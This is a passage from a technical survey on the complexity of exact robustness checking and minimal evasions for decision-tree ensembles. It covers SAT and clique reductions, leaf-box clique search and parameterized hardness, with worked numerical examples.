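In that proof, the gap comes from missing the requested prediction, and the distance hardly matters. The distance could not produce the gap because the inputs are yes/no features. Two rows with d such features differ in at most d places, so once an evasion is known to exist, the estimate "d" is at most d times too high. Artelt and colleagues add that continuous features remain largely unexplored in work of this kind. The far stump covers continuous features for tree ensembles, and it concerns r* itself.

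*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) rules out a much smaller approximation factor for neural networks. It shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the minimal L1 change within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. The proof reduces from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

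All these results concern guarantees given in advance for every model and row. A method can still give a provably good result on a particular row. For example, if a verifier certifies a radius of 0.48 and an attack finds an evasion at 0.50, then r* lies between those values and is known to within about 4%.

### Majority votes

In a voting ensemble every tree counts equally, so a single false clause can't outweigh all the others. If each clause tree simply outputs "yes" when its clause is true, it is easy to find an assignment that gets a majority for "yes". Any assignment has an opposite, in which every variable has the other value. A clause that is false under one is true under the other, so at least one of the two makes half or more of the clauses true. With an odd number of clauses, that is a majority, so trying both assignments is enough.

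Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, get around this by padding the vote. They start from a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which joins its terms with "or", while each term joins literals with "and". For a DNF formula with n terms, their forest has

- n trees, one per term, each of which outputs 1 if its term is true and 0 otherwise;
- n − 1 trees with a single leaf, which always output 1.

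The forest has 2n − 1 trees, so a majority is n votes and no tie can occur. If at least one term is true, class 1 gets at least n votes. If no term is true, class 1 gets only the n − 1 votes from the constant trees and loses. The forest therefore outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true.

Izza and Marques-Silva built this forest to study sufficient sets of features. They proved that deciding whether a set is sufficient, with no feature to spare, is complete for a class called Dᴾ, which combines an NP question with a coNP question. But the same forest also settles the evasion question. The statement "some clause is false" is a DNF formula with one term per clause, since a clause is false exactly when all its literals are. For the four-clause formula the terms are

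- not a, not b and not c;
- a, not b and not d;
- b, c and not d;
- a, b and d.

The forest has seven trees, three of which always vote for class 1. The row (1, 0, 0, 0) makes the second term true, so class 1 gets 1 + 3 = 4 votes and wins. The row (1, 0, 0, 1) makes no term true, so class 1 gets 3 votes and loses. The forest predicts class 0 exactly when the row satisfies the original 3-SAT formula, so evading the forest from (1, 0, 0, 0) means finding a satisfying assignment. The certificate is again one leaf per tree, but checking it means counting votes instead of adding scores.

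A majority vote needs nearly twice as many trees as the sum, and almost half of them have no split. Training seldom produces such trees, but a tree whose output is constant throughout the radius has the same effect. A stump that outputs 1 if z ≤ M and 0 otherwise can replace each constant tree. Moving z past M flips all n − 1 of these votes, and one true clause then supplies the last vote needed. Under L∞, r* is again 0.5 or M, so it is as hard to approximate for majority votes as for sums.

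Ordyniak and colleagues prove separately that, for majority votes, deciding whether any row gets the other label remains NP-hard even if every member of the ensemble has constant size. Their proof starts from a problem about networks and also pads the vote with copies of a fixed model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* builds on the DNF forest and covers weighted votes too. It states that the evasion question in L0 is NP-complete for tree ensembles, and that checking whether a proposed set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete, although it is easy for one tree.

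A forest can be merged into one equivalent tree whose leaf boxes can then be searched, but that tree can be exponentially larger than the forest. For example, any tree equivalent to the decision set with m rules of the form "accept if aᵢ and bᵢ are both 1" needs at least 2ᵐ rejecting leaves. The padded vote expresses the same rules with m trees of three leaves each and m − 1 constant trees. For m = 50, the forest has 99 trees and 199 leaves in total, while an equivalent single tree needs more than 10¹⁵ leaves. The 2ᵐ lower bound holds whether or not P equals NP.

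## Exact checking as a search for cliques among leaf boxes

Testing every combination of leaves, one from each tree, would give an exact check. Many combinations contain two incompatible leaves, so a search can drop a combination as soon as it finds such a pair. Chen and colleagues organise this search with a graph that records which leaves are compatible.

### The graph

For a given row and L∞ radius ε, the graph has one vertex for each leaf whose box contains some row within ε of the given one, and an edge between two vertices when their boxes overlap. Boxes from the same tree never overlap, so the graph is K-partite, meaning that its vertices fall into K parts, one per tree, with no edges inside a part. A K-clique is a set of K vertices with an edge between every two of them, so it must contain exactly one leaf from each tree.

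Take the row (5, 5) and a sum-ensemble of three trees, with a name for each leaf:

- Tree U: if x1 ≤ 6, −5 (leaf U1); otherwise +3 (U2).
- Tree V: if x2 ≤ 6, −1 (V1); otherwise, if x1 ≤ 6, +2 (V2); otherwise −2 (V3).
- Tree W: if x1 ≤ 3, +2 (W1); otherwise, if x1 ≤ 8, −3 (W2); otherwise +4 (W3).

The row reaches U1, V1 and W2, for a total of −9. At a radius of 2.5, each feature can take any value from 2.5 to 7.5. Leaf W3 requires x1 above 8, so it gets no vertex. The other seven leaves each get one, and 12 of the 16 pairs from different trees have an edge. The pairs U1–V3, U2–V2, U2–W1 and V3–W1 have no edge because the two leaves in each pair require incompatible values of x1.

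There are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 ways to pick one leaf from each tree. Six of them are cliques:

| Clique | Rows that reach all three leaves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| U1, V1, W1 | x1 ≤ 3, x2 ≤ 6 | −4 |
| U1, V1, W2 | 3 < x1 ≤ 6, x2 ≤ 6 | −9 |
| U1, V2, W1 | x1 ≤ 3, x2 > 6 | −1 |
| U1, V2, W2 | 3 < x1 ≤ 6, x2 > 6 | −6 |
| U2, V1, W2 | 6 < x1 ≤ 8, x2 ≤ 6 | −1 |
| U2, V3, W2 | 6 < x1 ≤ 8, x2 > 6 | −2 |

No total is positive, so the row is robust at this radius. The fast check, which adds up each tree's best reachable score, gives 3 + 2 + 2 = +7, so it must output "unknown".

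### Why overlap in pairs is enough

The edges of a clique guarantee only that each pair of its leaves overlaps, but an evasion needs a single row that reaches all of them. For most shapes, pairwise overlap doesn't guarantee that such a row exists. For example, the regions x1 > 0, x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0 overlap in pairs, but no point lies in all three. Oblique trees can have leaves shaped like the third region, so the method doesn't directly apply to them.

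A set of boxes has a point in common exactly when every two of the boxes overlap. Suppose first that the boxes are intervals on a line, (l₁, r₁], (l₂, r₂] and so on, and that every two of them overlap. Let l be the largest lower end and r the smallest upper end. These ends belong either to one interval or to two overlapping intervals, so l < r, and every number in (l, r] lies in all the intervals. Two boxes with several features overlap exactly when their intervals overlap on every feature, so the argument applies to each feature separately. The common intervals together form a box that lies inside every box in the set.

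Under L∞ the ball of permitted rows is also a box, since each feature can independently take any value from v − ε to v + ε, where v is its current value. The argument therefore covers the ball along with the leaves (the ball's closed lower end makes no difference). If K leaf boxes overlap in pairs and each one overlaps the ball, some row in the ball reaches all K leaves. Conversely, any row in the ball reaches one leaf per tree, and those leaves form a clique because they all contain that row. The evasion question is thus whether the graph has a K-clique of leaves that each overlap the ball and whose total has the other sign.

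With more than two classes, gradient boosting usually trains a separate group of K trees for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. For each rival class, Chen and colleagues combine its trees with those of the original class in one ensemble, giving the two groups opposite signs. The ensemble's output is then the difference between the two classes' totals, and its graph has 2K parts. With ten classes and 20 trees per class, an exact check has to examine nine ensembles of 40 trees, and r* is the smallest of the nine distances.

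### Counting the cliques

Chen and colleagues list the cliques by adding one tree at a time. The search first compares every leaf of the first tree with every leaf of the second and keeps the nonempty intersections. Each intersection is a box, so the search can treat it as a single leaf, which they call a pseudo node, and compare it with the leaves of the third tree. In the example, Trees U and V give four such boxes. Comparing them with the two reachable leaves of Tree W takes eight tests and produces six boxes. Each test compares at most d pairs of intervals, however many leaves went into the pseudo node. In an arbitrary graph, the search would have to compare the new vertex with every vertex already in the clique.

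Their theorem states that exact checking of K trees, with at most n leaves per tree and d features, takes

min{O(nᴷ), O((2Kn)ᵈ)} time.

The first expression is the number of ways to pick one leaf per tree. It is polynomial when K is fixed, so checking three trees with n leaves each takes at most about n³ steps. The second is polynomial when d is fixed, however many trees there are. Both expressions count cliques, and comparing boxes multiplies the running time by a factor polynomial in K, n and d.

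The second expression comes from the graph's boxicity, the smallest number of dimensions in which the graph can be drawn as boxes, one per vertex, so that two boxes overlap exactly when their vertices share an edge. A graph showing which of a day's meetings overlap in time has boxicity at most 1, because each meeting is an interval. The leaf graph has boxicity at most d, because the leaf boxes are such a drawing. Chandran, Francis and Sivadasan, in *Geometric representation of graphs in low dimension using axis parallel boxes*, note that a graph with m vertices and boxicity d has only O((2m)ᵈ) maximal cliques, meaning cliques that no further vertex can join. This is because, if the boxes include their boundaries, a point common to all the boxes in a maximal clique can slide along each axis until it meets the end of one of those boxes, without leaving any of them. The m boxes have two ends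 each along an axis, so each coordinate has at most 2m possible values. An ensemble has at most Kn leaves, which gives (2Kn)ᵈ.

Finding the boxicity of an arbitrary graph is hard, and Chandran and colleagues cite a proof that even deciding whether it is at most 2 is NP-complete. A checker of tree ensembles doesn't have to solve this problem because the trees supply the boxes.

For trees there is also a more elementary argument, which gives a smaller count. In the example, the thresholds 3 and 6 on x1 and 6 on x2 cut the permitted square into 3 × 2 = 6 cells, one for each clique. Rows in the same cell pass the same tests, so one row per cell is enough to try. An ensemble with M splits on d features has at most (M/d + 1)ᵈ cells. For 100 trees with eight leaves each, M is 700, and the three counts are roughly:

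| Features | nᴷ | (2Kn)ᵈ | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 2.6 million | 120,000 |
| 3 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 4 billion | 13 million |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 10³² | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 10¹⁶⁰ | 6 × 10⁵⁸ |

An exact check by brute force is practical with two or three features but not with ten, unless the radius is small enough to leave most thresholds outside the ball. Only thresholds inside the ball create cells, so a feature with no thresholds there does not increase the number of cells.

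### How far the exponent can fall

Geometers have studied almost the same problem without the trees. In the depth problem, the input is a set of N boxes and the task is to find a point that lies in as many of them as possible. In the weighted version each box has a weight, and the task is to find the point with the largest total. Exact checking is a case of the weighted version, with the leaf boxes cut down to the ball and the leaf scores as weights. (Adding a constant to all the scores of one tree shifts every total equally, so the weights can all be made positive.)

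*Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques* (Gorbachev and Künnemann, 2023) reports that the best algorithms for the depth problem take about N^(d/2) steps, and that this exponent is tight for the weighted version under a conjecture about finding cliques in weighted graphs. For a fixed number of features, an exact check can therefore run in about (Kn)^(d/2) steps, roughly the square root of the bound that Chen and colleagues give. With ten features and 800 leaves, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ steps instead of 10³², ignoring constant factors.

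The exponent probably has to keep growing with d. Any box can be turned into a tree with 2d splits that gives the box's weight inside it and 0 outside, so a fast exact check for sum-ensembles would also solve the depth problem fast. Gorbachev and Künnemann point out that an algorithm for the depth problem whose exponent grew more slowly than d would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their lower bounds rest on a different conjecture, the 3-uniform hyperclique hypothesis. Under this conjecture, in a network whose links each join three points, looking for a group of k points in which every three are linked takes about as long as trying all the groups. If the conjecture holds, the exponent for the depth problem is at least 1.904 in four dimensions, where the known algorithm achieves 2, and at least about d/3 when d is large.

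### What the translation proves

Exact checking is hard, but reducing it to a search for cliques doesn't prove this, even though finding a largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard. The reduction shows that a fast clique algorithm would give a fast check. It doesn't rule out an easier way to check that avoids clique search.

Consider an ensemble of K stumps, each on its own feature, with both leaves of every stump within reach. Leaves of different stumps always overlap, so the graph has every possible edge except the K edges between the two leaves of a stump. It therefore has 2ᴷ cliques of size K. Chandran and colleagues cite this graph as having the largest boxicity possible for its size, which is half the number of vertices. The exact check is still trivial, because the fast check is exact under L∞ when no two trees share a feature. For K = 50, the fast check compares 50 pairs of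 numbers, while listing the cliques would produce about 10¹⁵ of them.

Finding some K-clique in the leaf graph takes no search, because the leaves that the original row reaches form one. Finding a K-clique with a positive total is harder, and the reduction from 3-SAT is the evidence that it is hard in general. Proving hardness from the clique problem requires turning an arbitrary graph into trees, which is possible even with very few splits per tree.

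### Other boxes and other norms

The argument about overlaps requires only that the ball be a box, so any other box can replace it, as Chen and colleagues note. A box can set a separate limit for each feature, which is more useful for tabular data than a single radius. For example, a lender could allow income to rise by up to 5, debt to fall by up to 10 and age not to change, and the graph would need no other adjustment.

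The same method can also identify features that can't flip a row's prediction by themselves. Every feature of the row is held fixed except one, which may take any value. If no clique has a total of the opposite sign, changing that feature alone never flips the prediction. This check is fast even for large ensembles because the permitted rows form a line, so a free feature with 200 thresholds gives at most 201 cells to try. More generally, the d in the bound needs to count only the features that are free to vary.

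Under L2 the ball is round, and a clique may have no permitted row. Put the original row at the origin with a radius of 1, and suppose that one tree has a leaf for x1 > 0.8 and another has a leaf for x2 > 0.8. Each leaf is at distance 0.8, so both get a vertex. Their boxes overlap, for instance at (0.9, 0.9), so they get an edge. But a row in both boxes must have both coordinates above 0.8, which puts it more than √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13 from the origin, outside the radius. Under L∞ the same intersection is at distance 0.8, so it contains permitted rows. Wang and colleagues give an example of this failure for L1.

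Checking the distance for each pair of leaves is not enough either. With a third feature and leaves for x1 > 0.6, x2 > 0.6 and x3 > 0.6, each pair intersects at distance 0.85, within the radius, but all three intersect at distance 1.04, outside it. A checker therefore has to measure the distance to the intersection of the whole clique, and Wang and colleagues add this test. The intersection is still a box, so computing its distance takes O(d) time, as for a single leaf, and the checker discards the clique if the distance is above ε. (The listing in their appendix reverses the comparison and would discard the reachable cliques instead.) Their procedure applies the test once it has merged all the trees in a group. It could also apply the test after every merge, because adding a leaf never brings the intersection closer.

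A checker without the test would still never label a vulnerable row robust, since every reachable combination remains a clique. But it could report an evasion that lies outside the radius, so the radius it computed would be only a certified lower bound.

For L0, an exact checker can instead search separately for each set of fields the attacker might change. If the attacker can change two of 50 fields to any values, there are 1,225 pairs to check. For each pair, the permitted rows form a box with two free features, so the original method works without a distance test. The number of boxes grows quickly with the budget, reaching about 2.1 million for five fields.

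### Merging trees in groups

Real ensembles usually have too many trees and features for either bound to help. Chen and colleagues therefore stop the clique search early and use its partial result as a certified lower bound.

Let v* be the highest total of any K-clique, and assume that the original row has a negative total. The row is robust if v* is not positive, so any upper bound on v* that is zero or less proves robustness. The total from the fast check is one upper bound on v*.

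To tighten the bound obtained by summing the best leaf score of each tree, the method divides the trees into groups of T, typically two to four. Within each group, it lists all the T-cliques and replaces each with a pseudo node that holds the common box and the sum of the scores. The new bound is the sum of the best pseudo node scores, one from each group. The method then merges T groups into one in the same way, and repeats this until a single group holds all the trees. The bound never rises from one level to the next, because a clique in a merged group consists of one clique from each of its smaller groups, so its score is at most the sum of their best scores.

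For the three trees above, suppose that U and V form the first group and W is added at the next level. The upper bounds on v* at four radii are:

| Trees merged | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9 | +2 | +7 | +9 |
| U and V | −9 | −1 | +4 | +6 |
| All three | −9 | −1 | −1 | +6 |

Without merging, the method can certify a radius of 1, because just beyond it U2 and V2 both come within reach and the sum turns positive. U2 and V2 don't overlap, so merging U and V rules out this combination, and the method can then certify every radius below 2. At 2, leaf W1 comes within reach, and the bound wrongly combines it with U2. Merging all three trees removes this error too and raises the certified radius to 3, which is r*, since raising x1 past 8 gives a total of +6.

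At radius 3.5 the second row of the table already has the exact answer. The best pseudo node of the first group consists of U2 and V1, the best leaf of W is W3, and their boxes overlap. Whenever the best boxes of all the groups overlap, they form a K-clique whose common box contains a real evasion, so the search can stop.

The choice of groups affects how quickly the bound falls. At radius 2.5, merging V and W first would leave it at +7, while merging U and W first would lower it to +2. Merging early helps most when trees conflict over the same features, but the procedure that Chen and colleagues describe groups neighbours in the list.

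They also give a second way to combine the groups, which finds the path with the highest total that takes one node from each group in order and follows an edge at every step. Dynamic programming does this efficiently by storing, for each node, the best total of any path that ends there. In the example, with no merging, the best path at radius 2.5 is U2, V1, W1, with a total of +4. U2 and W1 don't overlap, so this path isn't a clique, but the method doesn't check that pair because their groups aren't adjacent in the order. When only two groups remain, every path is a clique and the bound is exact.

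Each of these bounds applies to one radius. A larger radius can only add vertices, so the bound never falls as the radius grows, and a binary search finds the largest radius the method can certify. Chen and colleagues use ten search steps. They normally stop after a few levels, where the certified radius was often close to r* in their experiments.

Continuing to the last level would always give the exact answer, but the groups become too large. With eight leaves per tree and T = 2, a group can have 64 pseudo nodes after one level, 4,096 after two, 17 million after three and nearly 3 × 10¹⁴ after four. An ensemble of 100 trees needs seven levels, and the last one lists every K-clique in the original graph. Conflicts between leaves often keep the real numbers far below these maximums, but unless P = NP, they can't keep them low enough for this exact check to run in polynomial time on every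 ensemble.

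## Ensembles with few trees or few features: the reduction from clique

With ten trees of 1,000 leaves each, the clique search among leaf boxes may have to examine 10³⁰ combinations, because the number of trees is the exponent in its running time. A check that took 2ᴷ × m² steps for K trees with at most m leaves each would also be exponential in the number of trees, but would need only about a billion steps for the same ten trees. Parameterised complexity distinguishes these two running times, whereas the usual division between P and NP-hard problems does not, because both times are polynomial once K is fixed.

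### Fixed-parameter tractable, XP and W[1]-hard

In a parameterised problem, each input comes with a number k, called the parameter. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) × Nᶜ, where N is the length of the input, f is a computable function and c is a constant that doesn't depend on k. It is in the larger class XP if some algorithm solves it in time N to the power f(k), which is polynomial for each fixed k, but with an exponent that can grow with k.

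Minimum vertex cover is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the cover. Every link needs at least one of its ends in the cover, so an algorithm can pick an uncovered link, try adding each end in turn, and repeat. For a cover of ten points this gives at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches, however large the network is. Searching for a clique of ten points by trying every group of ten takes far longer, because a network of 1,000 points has about 2.6 × 10²³ such groups. Better algorithms lower the exponent on the number of points, but it still grows with the size of the clique.

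Clique is the standard hard problem of parameterized complexity. A problem is W[1]-hard if clique reduces to it in fixed-parameter tractable time, with the new parameter bounded by a function of the old one. The reduction from 3-SAT doesn't bound the number of trees this way, because it makes one tree for each clause and so longer formulas give more trees. It therefore can't show whether the problem is still hard for ensembles with few trees.

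A W[1]-hard problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm unless FPT = W[1]. Assuming FPT ≠ W[1] is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, since P = NP would make FPT and W[1] equal. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that the two classes differ, but they could differ even if the hypothesis is false.

Some problems are harder than W[1]-hard, because they remain NP-hard when the parameter is a constant. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* gives the example of colouring a network so that linked points get different colours, which is NP-hard with only three colours. Unless P = NP, such a problem isn't in XP.

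### Explanations as evasions

Most of the results about ensembles with few trees come from research on explaining predictions, which uses other names for the same questions. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to flip the prediction. Changing a yes/no feature means flipping it, so the size of the smallest contrastive explanation is r* in L0.

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is a robustness question in which those features are frozen and the others can take any value. The permitted rows form a box, with a limit of zero on changes to each frozen feature. If the set is empty, the question is whether every row gets the same prediction. Ordyniak and colleagues call such a model homogeneous, and they derive their hardness results for ensembles from the difficulty of recognising homogeneous models.

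A yes/no feature can be treated as a numerical feature with a threshold of 0.5, so these hardness results also hold for numerical features. Not all of the algorithms carry over this way, because a numerical feature can have many thresholds.

### Merging a few trees into one

When an ensemble has few trees, an exact check can combine them into a single tree. Ordyniak and colleagues replace every leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second tree, then replace every leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on. The path to a leaf of this product tree passes through one leaf of each original tree. The new leaf's label is found by counting those leaves' votes or, in a sum-ensemble, adding their scores.

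The lender's three trees have 2, 2 and 3 leaves, so their product has 12. Five of these have contradictory tests, such as income ≤ 40 and income > 42. The other seven are:

| Income | Debt | Votes of A, B and C | Label | Change from (36, 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≤ 40 | ≤ 10 | deny, approve, deny | deny | |
| ≤ 40 | > 10 | deny, deny, deny | deny | |
| 40 to 42 | ≤ 10 | approve, approve, deny | approve | (4, 3) |
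| 40 to 42 | > 10 | approve, deny, deny | deny | |
| > 42 | ≤ 10 | approve, approve, approve | approve | (6, 3) |
| > 42 | 10 to 30 | approve, deny, approve | approve | (6, 0) |
| > 42 | > 30 | approve, deny, deny | deny | |

For every norm, the leaf-box method for a single tree now finds the smallest change that flips the applicant's classification, which is (6, 0) in L0 and L1 and (4, 3) in L2 and L∞.

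A product of K trees with at most m leaves each has at most mᴷ leaves. With 64 leaves per tree, this bound is 262,144 for three trees, and a laptop can search that many leaves almost instantly. The bound is about a billion for five trees, 10¹⁸ for ten, and 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ for 100.

Other methods for single trees also work for ensembles of this kind. For example, if linear constraints link the columns, the check can solve one linear program for each accepting leaf of the product. Finding the smallest sufficient set remains NP-hard, as it is for one tree, but *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* shows that the satisfiability solvers used for NP problems can be applied to it when the number of trees is fixed. Without a limit on the number of trees, the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, which most theorists believe is larger than NP.

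The method works because each tree contributes only a short list of boxes. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* proves that an ensemble of just two linear models is already hard, by a reduction from the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a target T. One model accepts if the chosen numbers add up to at least T, and the other if they add up to at most T. Both accept only if the total is exactly T, so rows that both accept can be very hard to find even though each model's rule is simple.

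### From cliques to a handful of trees

Building the product tree solves the evasion question in XP time when the parameter is the number of trees. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the question is also W[1]-hard for this parameter, so it has no fixed-parameter algorithm unless FPT = W[1].

They start from multicoloured clique, a version of the clique problem that is also W[1]-hard. The points of a network have k colours, no link joins two points of the same colour, and the question is whether one can choose a point of each colour so that every two chosen points are linked. Take a network with three red, three green and three blue points, each colour numbered from 1 to 3, and these links:

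- red–green: 1–1, 2–1, 2–3 and 3–2;
- red–blue: 1–2, 2–3 and 3–1;
- green–blue: 1–1, 2–2 and 3–3.

Its only three-coloured clique consists of red 2, green 3 and blue 3.

The ensemble has one yes/no feature for each point, with 1 meaning "chosen", and one tree for each pair of colours. The red–green tree tests all six red and green features. It votes yes only if exactly one red and one green point are chosen and those two are linked. The other two trees do the same for their colours. Two more trees always vote no, so the ensemble outputs yes only if all three pair trees vote yes. The row with no points chosen gets five no votes. The row with red 2, green 3 and blue 3 chosen gets three yes votes, and it is the only row for which the ensemble outputs yes.

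Each pair tree needs one accepting leaf for each link between its two colours, so its size is polynomial in the size of the network. For k colours there are k(k − 1)/2 pair trees and k(k − 1)/2 − 1 constant trees. Ten colours give 89 trees in total, regardless of the size of the network. A fixed-parameter algorithm for the evasion question, with the number of trees as the parameter, would therefore give one for clique.

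The problem is also hard when parameterized by the number of trees and the number of changed features together, because any evasion from the empty row changes exactly k features. It remains hard even if every tree tests the features in the same order, a restriction that makes some other problems easier.

The published proof contains a small gap. Its pair trees test only points that have a link to the other colour, so the ensemble can accept a row that contains no clique. Suppose there are two red points, a and b, one green point and one blue point, with links a–green, b–blue and green–blue. If all four points are chosen, every pair tree votes yes, because the red–green tree does not test b and the red–blue tree does not test a. But there is no clique, because neither red point is linked to both the green and the blue point. Making each tree test every point of its two colours, as in the description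 above, closes the gap. So does first deleting every point that has no neighbour in some other colour, repeating until none is left.

### Few features don't help enough

That construction uses one feature per point, so it doesn't show whether evasion is hard when there are few features. With d yes/no features, there are only 2ᵈ possible inputs to try, or about a million for 20 features, however many trees the model has. The evasion question is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in d when the features are yes/no.

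The problem is W[1]-hard for numerical columns. The following derivation adapts Ordyniak and colleagues' proof for yes/no features. It uses one feature for each colour instead of one for each point, and the feature's value selects a point of that colour. In the example the features are xR, xG and xB, each with thresholds at 1.5 and 2.5. A value of at most 1.5 selects point 1, a value above 1.5 and up to 2.5 selects point 2, and anything higher selects point 3. Each pair of colours again has a tree, which outputs 1 if the two selected points are linked and 0 if they aren't. The ensemble accepts if the total is above 2.5.

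| Tree | Score of (1, 1, 2) | Score of (2, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Red–green | 1 | 1 |
| Red–blue | 1 | 1 |
| Green–blue | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 |

The model rejects (1, 1, 2) and accepts (2, 3, 3). All accepted rows select the network's only clique, so evading the model from (1, 1, 2) requires moving xR past 1.5, xG past 2.5 and xB past 2.5. That gives r* = 1.5 in L∞, 2.5 in L1, about 1.66 in L2 and 3 in L0.

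In general, k colours with n points each give k features and k(k − 1)/2 trees with n² leaves each. The total exceeds k(k − 1)/2 − ½ exactly when every two selected points are linked. The starting row can select any two unlinked points of different colours; if none exist, finding a clique is trivial. A radius of n in L∞, or k in L0, then includes every combination of points, as do large enough radii in L1 and L2. The evasion question is therefore W[1]-hard in all four norms, even when the number of features and the number of trees are both parameters.

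A model with ten columns and 45 trees can thus encode the search for a ten-point clique in a network of any size. With 1,000 points per colour, the thresholds cut the space of rows into 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ cells, one for each way of choosing one point of each colour. Counting cells gives a far smaller bound than merging trees, since 45 trees with a million leaves each would give a bound of 10²⁷⁰ on the size of the product.

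This reduction needs about k²/2 trees to encode a clique of k points, which leaves open whether the exponent K in mᴷ is necessary. A different reduction uses only k trees but needs many more features. It keeps the k selecting features and adds a yes/no feature for every two points of different colours that are not linked. Each colour has one tree, which reads the selected point and then tests all the extra features that involve it. For each unlinked pair, one point requires the extra feature to be 1 and the other requires it to be 0. The tree outputs 1 if all the requirements of its selected point hold, and 0 otherwise.

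All k trees can score 1 together only if every two selected points are linked, meaning that the points form a clique. Each tree has at most about kn² leaves. If the exponent in some exact check's running time grew much more slowly than the number of trees, then some clique algorithm would have an exponent that grew much more slowly than the size of the clique.

### Other quantities that might be small

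The table below lists the main candidate parameters. M is the total number of splits, and the running times leave out polynomial factors.

| What is small | Time for an exact check | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trees, K | mᴷ | No, W[1]-hard |
| Number of numerical features, d | (M/d + 1)ᵈ | No, W[1]-hard even with few trees |
| Number of yes/no features, d | 2ᵈ | Yes |
| Number of trees and leaves per tree | mᴷ | Yes |
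| Number of changed features, k (L0 only) | (M + d)ᵏ | No, W[1]-hard |
| Size of the largest tree | exponential | No, NP-hard at a constant size |

Each "no" assumes that FPT ≠ W[1], except the last, which assumes only that P ≠ NP.

**Number of trees.** *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* adds that checking a sufficient set is coW[1]-complete when the parameter is the number of trees, which makes it exactly as hard as clique. It is no harder than clique because a fixed-parameter algorithm for clique would give one for this check. K trees can produce at most 2ᴷ combinations of votes. For each combination that gives the other class, a checker can delete the leaves that don't match it and look for a K-clique among the remaining leaf boxes.

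For r* in L0, the same paper proves that the problem is W[1]-hard and belongs to a larger class, W[P], but leaves open where it lies between the two. The same argument is hard to use here partly because the number of changed features depends on the whole combination of leaves. Two leaves that each need two changes may together need two, three or four. A graph that records only whether pairs of leaves overlap doesn't contain that information.

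The product tree gives a fixed-parameter algorithm when the parameters are the number of trees and the number of leaves per tree. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* presents this as a positive result for trees with few leaves, "even if the size |fᵢ| of each base-model" is arbitrarily large. But a binary tree with m leaves has exactly m − 1 splits, so limiting the leaves also limits the size of the tree, and K such trees have at most K(m − 1) splits in total. The parameters therefore bound the entire input, apart from unused columns and long decimals, and almost any solvable problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of its input. With 100 trees of two leaves each, the product tree can still have 2¹⁰⁰ leaves.

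Ordyniak and colleagues have a stronger result for yes/no features and majority votes. For each tree, they count only the leaves of the class that has fewer leaves. A tree that tests for one pattern of 1,000 feature values has 1,001 leaves, but only one is accepting, so its count is 1. The evasion question in L0 is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of trees and the largest such count, and both can stay small however large the model is.

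The proof translates the ensemble into a logical circuit and applies a general theorem about circuits with simple wiring. Rank-width measures how tangled the wiring is, and the proof shows that it is at most 3 × 2ˢ, where s is the sum of the counts over all the trees. For ten trees with a count of 1 each, the bound is 3,072. The running time grows quickly with rank-width, so the theorem classifies the problem but does not provide a practical check.

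When the parameter is the L0 budget k, the number of features that may change, the evasion question is in XP for any model that can classify a row quickly, including a neural network, provided that the features are yes/no. Ordyniak and colleagues' algorithm tries flipping every set of at most k features. With 1,000 features, there are about 166 million ways to flip three and 2.6 × 10²³ ways to flip ten.

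For numerical features in a tree ensemble, each change means choosing a feature and one of the intervals defined by its thresholds. With 700 splits on 50 features, there are 750 such choices, so there are about 280,000 candidates for two changes and 70 million for three. An exact check against an attacker who can forge two or three features is therefore practical for many models.

The exponent k can't disappear in this case either. Ordyniak and colleagues prove W[1]-hardness in the number of changes even for trees with at most five nodes, using many small trees instead of a few large ones. Let N be the number of points in the network and q the number of unlinked pairs, including pairs of the same colour. The ensemble contains:

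- N identical trees for each unlinked pair, which vote no if both points are chosen and yes otherwise;
- one tree for each point, which votes yes if that point is chosen;
- Nq − N + 2k − 1 trees that always vote no.

A majority needs Nq + k votes. Choosing any unlinked pair loses N votes, and the trees for single points can't make up the loss because there are only N. If the chosen points form a clique of size s, the total is Nq + s, which is enough only if s is at least k. The colours rule out cliques larger than k, so every evasion from the empty row changes exactly k features. For the nine-point network above, N = 9, q = 26 and k = 3. The ensemble has 473 trees, so the clique's 234 + 3 = 237 votes are just enough for a majority.

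### Are a few deep trees easier than many shallow ones?

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* draws a practical lesson from these results, recommending fewer but deeper trees over many shallow ones when it matters that explanations are quick to compute. If the total number of leaves stays at about 6,400, the bound from the product tree agrees:

| Trees | Leaves per tree | Bound on combinations |
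|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 2 | 10⁹⁶³ |
| 100 | 64 | 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ |
| 10 | 640 | 10²⁸ |
| 3 | 2,133 | 10¹⁰ |

The theory also supports the advice because an exact check takes polynomial time when an ensemble is limited to three trees, however deep they are, but the problem remains NP-hard when each tree is limited to five nodes.

But an ensemble with a poor bound can still be easy to check. Under L∞, the 3,200 stumps in the first row are the easiest ensemble to check despite having by far the worst bound, because a checker can add together all the stumps on each feature and then treat each feature separately.

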